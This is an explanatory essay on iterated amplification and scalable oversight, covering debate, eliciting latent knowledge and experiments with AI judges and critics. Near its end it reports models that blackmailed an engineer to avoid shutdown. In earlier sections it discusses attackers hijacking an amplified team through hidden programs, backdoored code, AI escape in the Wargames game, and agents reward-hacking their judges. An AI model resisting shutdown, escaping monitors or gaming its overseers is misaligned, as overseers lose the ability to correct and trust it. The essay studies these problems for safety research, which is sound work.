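Christiano had one encouraging example, which William Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). People recognise a cat at a glance but can't say how. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One debater may claim that the image shows a cat because there are pointy ears, then defend this by saying that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the debaters still disagree when they get down to a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily, and that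 amplification could classify the image by following the same chain of claims up from the pixels.

This is weak evidence, partly because he played only three rounds. The debaters could also see the entire image and used what they saw to choose their claims. A team whose members each see only a few pixels would have to find the ears without anyone seeing the whole image.

Sudden insight raises the same difficulty. The commenter who brought it up in the prize thread thought the brain was probably searching a large space of ideas, using frameworks and habits the person can't observe. If H can't describe those habits, the team has to search without them.

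#### The tree-search example

The commenters' test case was searching for a string of zeros and ones. Trying every string of length d takes 2^d checks, or about a trillion when d is 40.

Christiano answered that an ordinary reinforcement learner can't search an exponentially large space either. AlphaZero explores only a small part of the tree of possible moves, using its network to choose which part, and amplification can use distilled agents in the same way.

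A modest guide lets a team search much longer strings. If it removes enough bad branches that each extra digit multiplies the work by 1.41 instead of 2, a team that can run 1,024 checks can search strings of 20 digits instead of 10. If each digit multiplies the work by only 1.2, the team can search strings of 38 digits.

This works only if a guide the agent learned on short strings still helps with longer ones. A sceptical commenter gave an example in which it doesn't. Each problem comes with a code, t, and the task is to find a string that fits it. While training on 10-digit strings, the agent discovers that the first digit is almost always 0 if t contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. The agent can then skip half the strings.

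H's team now receives an 11-digit problem. H asks one copy of the agent for a solution that starts with 0 and another copy for one that starts with 1. Each copy has 10 digits left to search, and neither can use the trick because H has already fixed the first digit. Together they may have to check 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 strings, the same as with no guide. The agent has learned something useful, but H can't apply it because H doesn't know what it is.

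Another commenter suggested also training the agent to estimate how likely a search from a given beginning is to succeed. H would ask for this estimate for both possible first digits and search the more promising half first. If this picks the right half 95% of the time and the team stops after finding a solution, it searches an average of 1.05 halves, or about 1,075 strings. If it searched the halves in random order, it would average 1.5 halves, or 1,536 strings. The worst case is still 2,048 strings.

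The sceptic replied that this helps only if the agent's knowledge takes the form of a probability for each beginning. The agent might instead have learned a procedure that turns t into a list of complete guesses. The scheme's defender thought that not every trick needs to carry over, as long as enough do for each round to search a little deeper. The defender also thought that a sufficiently capable learner would extend the procedure from 10 digits to 11 by itself.

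The defender conceded that, at some levels of ability, an unaligned agent might be able to solve a problem directly when an aligned one can't. The gap would close again if better learning algorithms made the aligned agent generalise well enough. The defender wasn't sure that these replies fixed the problem, but no one in the thread gave a realistic task on which the guides clearly fail to carry over. A task that reinforcement learning also fails at wouldn't count, since Christiano accepted that amplification could fail there too.

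### How much should each helper see?

Larger pieces would preserve more human skill, but Christiano keeps them small because a long input has more room for an attack, and a message that turns one copy of H against the user will turn the others too.

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to study anything in the input. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a limited set, and passes everything else on to other copies without looking at it. Christiano felt safe relying on about 10^8 possible questions containing no attack, and unsafe with 10^30. Saunders worked out roughly how much each helper could read at those sizes:

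| Kind of input | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The smaller size is practical to test. Christiano estimated that a person who writes a new question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Deliberately looking for weaknesses should find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions, so it is realistic to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. At the same rate of writing, ten people would need about 5 × 10^23 years to cover 10^30 questions.

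Limiting H to a small set of possible inputs has a serious drawback. If the set is small enough, engineers could record H's response to every input and replace H with the resulting table. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a huge number of table lookups could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth team could. He concluded that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, and that the AI would learn from that rather than learning to reason from humans in the usual sense.

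Christiano was more hopeful. If a table of this sort is universal, it is a small "core" of reasoning, and everything else comes from applying it enough times. He thought that if amplification works well, it has about a 50% chance of using a core people explicitly understand and a 50% chance of using a messy one learned from humans. He acknowledged that finding a small core seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. After studying the low-bandwidth version, Saunders became more nervous about whether the scheme would work.

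#### When is a piece simpler than the whole?

Splitting a question improves safety only if the pieces are simpler, so Christiano tried to define simplicity. He imagined a person generating questions at random by any sensible method. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

so rare questions are complex and common ones are simple. Half of the time, the person thinks of a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it.

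If every question has 16 subquestions, each question passes on 1/32 of its own probability to each subquestion. A subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. "When did this event happen?" is easily simple enough, because it could come up in asking what caused the Great Depression, what followed from the Spanish flu, and much else. A subquestion that contains an entire French sentence may not be, since few other questions would lead to it. Christiano was certain that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one, but it shows that translation is hard to make safe because the context a translator needs also makes the subquestion complex.

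### Can a team be safer than its members?

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He proposes doing this through meta-execution, in which no member reads the whole input. Each member handles a short message, which can contain pointers to other messages or members, and decides only what should happen next.

He gave the example of an agent that fails whenever it reads a particular phrase. Under meta-execution, one member of the team may read a single word, and another may learn only that a sentence consists of several words it can ask about. The team might understand the sentence without any member seeing the phrase. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the team itself is likely to put the phrase together, which should be harder than sending it.

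Each round needs to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. If finding one takes 10^8 attempts at first and every round makes it ten times harder, it takes 10^30 attempts after 22 rounds. If each round instead adds 10^8 attempts, the total after 22 rounds is only 2.3 × 10^9. Even if the difficulty did multiply, this would remove only weaknesses that came from H, not those introduced by the learning algorithm.

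Eric Langlois won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for arguing that a team of safe members may not be safe. He thought meta-execution was Turing complete, meaning that with suitable instructions it can carry out any computation a computer can. One message could hold a program's data and another could record the program's current position, while each member performed one trivial step. No member would see anything dangerous, but if an input encoded a program and the team ended up running it, whoever wrote the input would control the answer.

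Although the framework can run any program, a particular team might not run one hidden in its input. Langlois suspected that any team useful enough to answer general questions would do so, because computer systems very easily acquire the ability to run arbitrary programs. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker who can't add code to a computer gains control by stringing together fragments of code already there. Langlois also thought that some sequence of inputs could probably lead a person to carry out almost any computation, to the best of their ability.

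Limiting the inputs may even make such attacks harder to stop, leaving the team as a whole less secure even though each member is more secure. Langlois credits Saunders with pointing out that people might have to accept that harmful programs exist and hope that they are hard to find. But members who each see only a few words would struggle to notice that the whole document is a program.

This is an argument from analogy, and Christiano described it as an "intuition pump" for why the problem may be harder than it looks. An office computer can also run any program, yet it doesn't have to run every email attachment. A team could likewise try to separate its user's instructions from the material it has been asked to study. This is difficult because useful teams often have to follow procedures they find in that material, such as a method in a textbook. Testing members one at a time can't show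 whether the team will follow such procedures safely.

Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Saunders reports that Christiano also considered it possible to let H see large inputs, accept an insecure overseer, and rely on worst-case training to make the finished agent safe. This would preserve more ability but make the scheme depend more on methods that researchers have yet to develop.

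### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A team that splits questions well and resists attacks can still reach a wrong answer that checking can't correct. Beth Barnes and Christiano described such a case in *Debate update* (2020). They found that in debates between two AI systems, a dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain at least one false step, but neither debater can feasibly find it. They called these obfuscated arguments.

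For example, let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that N isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is prime, and supports this by dividing the range from 2 to √N into 1,000 parts and claiming that none contains a factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to find out roughly where the smaller factor lies, which no known method can feasibly do for a well-chosen N of this size. If the honest debater guesses, the claim it challenges will be true 99.9% of the time.

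Here the honest debater could show the judge the quick test. The problem becomes serious when the debater has no short proof and knows the conclusion is false only from long experience with similar cases. It can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but the judge can't accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, valid argument.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If H divides the range among 1,000 copies of A[n] and asks each whether its part contains a factor, every copy can sensibly answer "almost certainly not". H may combine these answers and conclude that N is prime. Careful members and an aligned team don't prevent this, because nobody is trying to mislead H. But an agent that learned from the results of its predictions could know the right answer from experience. The problem arises even if the AI design stays the same, because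 a larger network trained by the same algorithm can acquire more judgements that it can't justify step by step.

The best reply so far is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). In its protocol, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

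For the number N, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. A prover who doesn't know where the factor lies can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong. If the claims are treated as independent, the probability that they are all true is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so they no longer make a convincing case that N is prime, even though the estimator hasn't factored N. At 99.5% each, the combined probability falls below 1%.

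The same tactic would defeat a valid argument of the same shape. If all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one, an estimator can still lower each probability by half a percentage point. Each error is almost too small to expose, but together they make the conclusion seem very unlikely. The theorem therefore assumes that correct answers have stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps barely affect the conclusion. An argument with twenty separate lines of evidence, any fifteen of which would be enough, is much more stable than a chain of 1,000 essential steps.

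Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This improves on earlier protocols of this kind, in which a dishonest debater could do a little work and force the honest one to solve an intractable problem. But the theorem doesn't establish that the questions people most need answered have stable arguments, and long mathematical proofs may not. It also covers only what debaters can achieve if they play well, and training may not produce debaters who do. To use the result in iterated amplification, engineers would have to change how the overseer checks answers, but could keep the learning algorithm.

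### Knowledge that no question reaches

Somebody can at least state the disputed conclusion of an obfuscated argument, but a trained model may also know things that H's team never thinks to ask about or can't express in the team's own terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, made this its central problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

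The report describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera, the predictor may represent the theft internally while correctly predicting an image in which the diamond seems to be in place. ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

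People can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of them correctly. One translates the predictor's knowledge into plain language. The other reports what a person would believe after looking at the camera images. Their answers differ only when the images mislead people, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases, so more training data of the same sort wouldn't distinguish the two reporters.

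Amplification would provide better labels, since a team with many assistants can understand more than one person, but it might not solve the problem. ARC considered using AI to improve people's understanding in this way. Its counterexample was that training might discover better methods of prediction than people could reach by doing science, even with help. The second reporter could then imitate what the team would believe and still be wrong whenever the predictor contained knowledge the team lacked. A team that was universal in the strict sense would never lack such knowledge, so ARC's counterexample is a case in which universality fails.

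ARC also examined ways to make training favour the honest reporter, such as rewarding simplicity or speed, since simulating a person might take more work than reporting a fact. It found hypothetical cases in which the dishonest reporter would be simpler or faster. Honest reporting may still be easy in ordinary networks, but Christiano wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and by that standard the problem remained open.

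ARC has since moved towards analysing networks directly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's own view of the group's recent work, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without waiting for examples. Engineers would record each new structure as it forms in a network during training, and use these records to calculate how the network behaves. They would then train it until the estimated risk was acceptably small.

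The central rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole model or in any component. The approach still depends on splitting a problem into pieces, but the researcher notes that examining one neuron at a time would miss deception, because deception depends on how the parts interact. The pieces must be simple and also unable to "conspire against you." H's team faces the same difficulty when each member's step looks harmless.

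ARC has made progress but is still far from its goal. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random samples. The algorithm is accurate on average over networks with random parameters, but trained parameters are far from random. Training gives them structure, which ARC wants to find and use to improve the estimates. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet have one non-trivial example of this that it fully understands. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

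Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the diamond problem. It would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a reassuring image from a tampered camera. According to the researcher, nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work has mostly been set aside for now. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and he expects that ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years.

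### How much would a ceiling matter?

None of these objections proves that iterated amplification has a capability ceiling. The strongest show that it might be unable to learn particular kinds of knowledge, but it is unclear how much of what a powerful AI knows would be of those kinds. Christiano saw value even in a scheme with a ceiling, though he would have been far more pessimistic if someone had shown him that iterated amplification has one.

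How much a limit would matter depends on where it falls. A scheme that stopped improving at the level of a competent assistant would offer little protection against much more capable rivals. If it instead reached a level well above human experts, it could do much useful work before then, including work on a replacement. The translation example also suggests that the limit could vary by task, so an aligned agent might be far better than people at mathematics but worse than its rivals at tasks that depend on unexplained skill.

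Saunders thought that the version with large inputs could serve as a fallback if nothing better is ready in time. People would use it for limited tasks and a limited period while they prepared a method that scales further. He thought techniques for telling how far they could push it before it failed would then be very useful. The theory can describe the kinds of task on which amplification should stall, but it gives no way to calculate the round in which that will happen.

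## What have experiments shown?

Nobody has run iterated amplification long enough to learn in which round it stalls, which only an experiment could show. Researchers have instead tested parts of the scheme, first on small puzzles and more recently with language models as both overseers and agents.

### Learning from a program that splits questions

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on four other puzzles with exact answers besides the locker puzzle. In one, the agent had to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The others involved tracing a value through a chain of definitions, finding the root of a branching tree, and adding up all the entries in a table that fit a pattern with blanks. The program that replaced H split every question by a fixed recipe. Whenever it needed a basic fact about the puzzle, such as the number on one slip,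 it received the correct answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning, with an answer key. The amplified agent had no answer key but learned all five tasks almost as quickly. It needed slightly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to work out each answer before the agent could learn from it.

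The program handled only 6,000 requests for the task that was easiest to split and 24,000 for the hardest, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. The stand-in model learned from the requests the program handled and answered the others itself. If the same ratio held for people, training would take little of their time, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

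Training began with puzzles of size 8. Each time the agent could predict at least 85% of the team's answers, the puzzles grew, up to size 64. The agent was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also a little less accurate on each new level than the agent was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the agent at once. Errors therefore built up, but this puzzle has too few levels for them to do much damage.

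The learning algorithm stayed the same while the questions became harder, and training remained stable without an outside score to guide it. This supports part of Christiano's hope for a fixed design. It doesn't show whether the agent would stay aligned, because the program had no wishes for the agent to respect or betray, and the agent had nothing to gain by deception on these puzzles. The experiment also didn't test whether people can split up interesting real tasks, as the researchers acknowledged.

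### People working in small pieces

Ought (2018), a research organisation, used people and no machine learning to study when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees very little of the problem. It called this idea factored cognition. Its web app Mosaic let people answer a question by sending smaller questions to others. A second app, Relay, let them divide the work however they liked.

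*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people worked on a problem for ten minutes and then left it for someone else. One problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This is encouraging, but the case is an easy one because a primality test is a familiar tool with a clear purpose. General relativity, the subject in Christiano's textbook example, may contain few pieces like that.

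Failure in such trials would also be weak evidence. A few dozen people with limited time can build only a tiny part of the scheme's tree of helpers, so they might fail at a task that a vastly larger tree could manage. Trials of this size are therefore more useful for finding good ways to divide work than for showing that none exists.

### Summarising whole books

In the largest test of decomposition with human judges, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book.

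People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They judged each one only against the text the model had summarised, which could itself consist of summaries. Judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example, because people would have had to read far more.

The team then tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but human summaries were significantly better on average. The model's summaries contained much of the important information but often read like a list of events.

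Splitting the book also removed context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. A model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues suspected that other information would be even harder to recover, such as resentment that grows over many chapters and shows only in small details.

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than those from any single step, because mistakes at each level passed into the next. More training on higher levels of the tree did not fix this. A model trained only on the first group of 10 to 13 passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that each newly trained model writes slightly different summaries, so its input at the next level differs from the text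 it was trained on. Iterated amplification would have the same problem each time it added a new agent.

Wu and colleagues regarded their method as a form of iterated amplification, but they never distilled the whole process into a model that could summarize a book in one step. They also chose a task that people can do unaided, given enough time.

### Weaker models as supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2023)*, by Burns and colleagues, tested supervision without a team by training strong models on the imperfect labels of weaker ones. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)*, the strong models could outperform their supervisors, and a chain of intermediate models strengthened the effect.

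Later theoretical work found limits to this approach. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* shows that the weak model's quality limits what the strong model can learn, and warns that too much training makes the strong model copy its supervisor's mistakes. Like the car that copied its driver, a method with that weakness does badly on Christiano's test for scalability.

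In most recent experiments the overseer is weaker than the agent, whereas Christiano wanted it to be stronger. The experiments therefore show how well oversight works once the agent has surpassed the overseer, and how much a little help can restore it.

#### Skill ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change with the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is O, the overseer wins with probability

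p = 1 / (1 + 10^((O − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

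| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability? | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must find hidden bad behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

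A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so debate's lead over the other results is smaller than it looks. In the code result, more capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them any better.

#### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to model repeated oversight. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat more capable. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

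As a hypothetical example, suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that overseers and opponents gain skill at the same rate, one point for each point of general ability. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
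|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Each smaller step is safer, but a longer chain has more chances to fail. Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If opponents have the advantage at equal ability, a single step gives the best odds.

Christiano hoped the scheme would work indefinitely, but in this example it would not. With a constant 400-point advantage, no step can be more than 91% reliable, so the chance of success falls towards zero as the target becomes more capable. Under the formula, if overseers gain skill faster than opponents, each step is safer than the last, and the risks shrink quickly enough that the chance of success does not approach zero however long the chain gets. The fitted lines show overseers gaining skill faster than opponents in Mafia, debate and Wargames, but more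 slowly in code. But the calculation assumes that these lines continue far beyond the models the researchers tested, and an overseer whose skill levelled off first would lose its advantage.

This calculation is the closest quantitative model of repeated oversight, but the experiments tested only single steps of the chain, against opponents that the researchers had prompted to misbehave. The calculation also assumes that a successfully overseen model can be trusted to oversee the next one. In iterated amplification, this assumption is the distillation premise, and it needs separate evidence.

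### When does a critic help?

An overseer with a helper is closer to an amplified team. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer a question, then had the same model act as a critic and agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer with no critic. The questions came from 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check.

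The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, the score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 15.7 points out of 100. It rose by 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Pro could solve 62.5%. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards bad reasoning.

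In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge often didn't check what the critic wrote. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer itself in 67–82% of the cases it got right without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and tended to summarise the criticism instead. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that more discussion will not help a team whose members don't check one another's work.

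#### Human judges and AI judges

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examined 507 judgements by humans and more than 75,000 by AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

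When individual judges chose between two answers, their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. With weighted voting among several people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people answered a question related to the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could easily have been due to chance.

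AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the evidence for that fall was weaker. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even in larger groups.

In one experiment, panels of identical AI judges discussed cases, and a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The opposite happened in panels of different models. An amplified team consists largely of copies of one agent, so discussion among them could spread a mistake as well as correct it.

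The two studies' results may differ because debate helps mainly when the judge can check the debaters' claims. A judge can run through a program with a given input or compare a rule with a grid. Verifying a claim about an unfamiliar technology from a short exchange is much harder. Many of the AI judges also already knew the answer.

#### Criticism of criticism

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing (2025)* describes a test with one more level, in which annotators answered questions, criticised answers, and then criticised the criticisms. On mathematics problems from China's university entrance examination, accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for criticism and 90.6% for criticism of criticism. Part of the gain came from extra effort, since a majority vote among people who spent comparable effort on answers alone reached 81.8%. The remaining gain of about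 9 points suggests that judging an argument can be easier than producing one, at least for two levels of criticism on school mathematics.

Limited judges can also be combined without splitting the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision (2025)* proposes asking specialists only to rule out answers within their own fields. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but could say that it isn't heart disease. This approach may suit tasks that people can't easily decompose.

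### What happens when the agent trains against its overseer?

None of these tests trained an agent against the judge. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may fail once an agent has practised winning its approval thousands of times. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's judgements as the reward for training another model.

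Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own and did not change during training. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

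Without a critic, the agent soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the agent kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%.

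The difference in peak accuracy is small, but stability matters more because, on a task with no answer key, engineers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and couldn't stop training at the right time. Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge was exploited sooner, and that adding another round to the debate compensated for this. This is some evidence that rearranging the same parts can help a system cope with a wider gap in ability, as a fixed design would need to.

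The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every case, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They report that similar work by Wells and colleagues raised the agent's accuracy, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The word limit is a practical fix for one way of exploiting the judge, but a more capable critic might find another that works within 150 words.

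Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to behave badly before training it. The rewards largely overrode this instruction, and debate worked better than the judge alone. But an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than a hidden goal the network has learned. The experiment also had only one judge and one generation of agents, so the trained agent never joined a team to oversee the next.

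### What do laboratories use instead?

No laboratory appears to train its main models with iterated amplification as such. Elasky and colleagues write that when a program can't check the answer, training relies substantially on labels from human experts and ratings from language models. *SAGE-32B (2026)* describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, but its 5 million training examples come from a larger model made by DeepSeek. The student model learns from this stronger model, and no person works with copies of the student to produce a better one.

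A related method trains a model on its own longer reasoning. The model works through a problem at length, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The extra thinking time serves as the amplification step, much as search does in AlphaGo Zero. But when the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, the method doesn't cover the tasks iterated amplification was meant for, because a program can't check their answers.

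*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners (2026)* describes another related method, which is closer to the original two-step scheme. A weak model comments on a stronger model's work. The stronger model does better with good comments, and it is then trained to do as well without them. This amounts to one round of amplification and distillation, with a weak critic in place of H. The method improved results on tests of following instructions and answering difficult science questions.

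These methods keep the parts of the scheme that improve performance and leave out most of the parts that were supposed to keep the agent aligned:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Safety parts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Ratings from another model | A person directing the overseer, and an overseer stronger than the agent |
| Debate training | A fixed judge who reads a critic's objections | An overseer that improves with the agent, and audits of the agent's private reasoning |
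| Longer reasoning | A program that checks the answer | Any judgement of how the agent reached the answer |
| Learning from a weak critic | The agent's own work after criticism | A person directing the team, and checks on what the agent is trying to do |

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the agent reasoned in private before it wrote its solution, and the judge saw only the solution. The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right, whereas the random audits in Christiano's scheme were meant to cover the reasoning too.

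None of the four methods requires worst-case training either. Engineers can add a red team to any of them, but the methods don't require an agent to pass the red team's tests before it helps train a successor, and the inductive argument depends on that condition. A laboratory that uses each model to rate the next therefore runs something like the loop of iterated amplification, but without the main reason for expecting alignment to survive it.

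### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has run many rounds of amplification and distillation with real people on tasks beyond human ability. Such an experiment would have to keep the learning algorithm fixed, let each trained agent join the next team, and measure the agents' honesty as well as their skill. It would also need more than three or four rounds, because that many successes could not show whether the risk falls with each round or stays the same.

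Measuring success is the hardest part, because people can't tell whether the final agent did a task well if the task is beyond them. Researchers can get around this by giving non-experts a problem and hiding the answer from them, as Kenton and colleagues did with a weak AI judge. This works in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. *Trustworthy Agentic AI (2026)*, a survey, also finds evidence for supervising agents step by step mainly in those two fields. According to the survey, it is too early to rank the main methods of overseeing AI agents in real-world use.

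Research is a much harder case because the quality of a research plan may not become clear for years. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* concludes that it is unclear whether iterated amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would work on such research tasks. Success in mathematics would show that the loop can remain stable and produce better agents, but people would still have to judge whether that result carried over to work that no program can check.

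## Have new techniques since 2018 brought new alignment problems?

No company has built a leading AI system by iterated amplification, so events since 2018 can't show whether the scheme would have failed. But they are a rough test of Christiano's other prediction, that each new technique for producing capable AI would raise its own alignment problem. In those eight years, engineers began tuning language models on people's ratings, gave the models tools and hours of working time, trained them to reason at length in writing, and ran them in large groups. Failures followed each change, and whether the prediction was right depends on whether existing methods could deal with them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models. Outside evaluators had less than a week in two of the most important cases.

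### Language models tuned on human ratings

Unlike the model-free agents Christiano worked on in 2018, language models learn from text before engineers tune them on people's ratings. This tuning makes a model more useful and is also the main safeguard on its behaviour.

This safeguard has the same weakness as the reward button of Christiano's party planner. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student who learns which flawed answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.

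Learning from text brought a less familiar problem. Human writing includes many stories about AI that turns on people, and a model may act like the AI in those stories in situations that its later training didn't cover. An agent that learned only from reward wouldn't have this problem, because it would never have read the stories. Christiano had warned that copying human expertise raises different problems from reinforcement learning.

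For a while this did little visible harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning on ratings of conversations had been enough to align models that people used mostly for chat, but stopped being enough when the models could take actions.

### Agents that work for hours with tools

An agent with tools may run on the same kind of network as a chatbot, but its outputs include commands that open files, run programs and send messages. It sees the results before it decides what to do next. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

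In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplace dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, the training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap that expectations from pretraining filled. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible.

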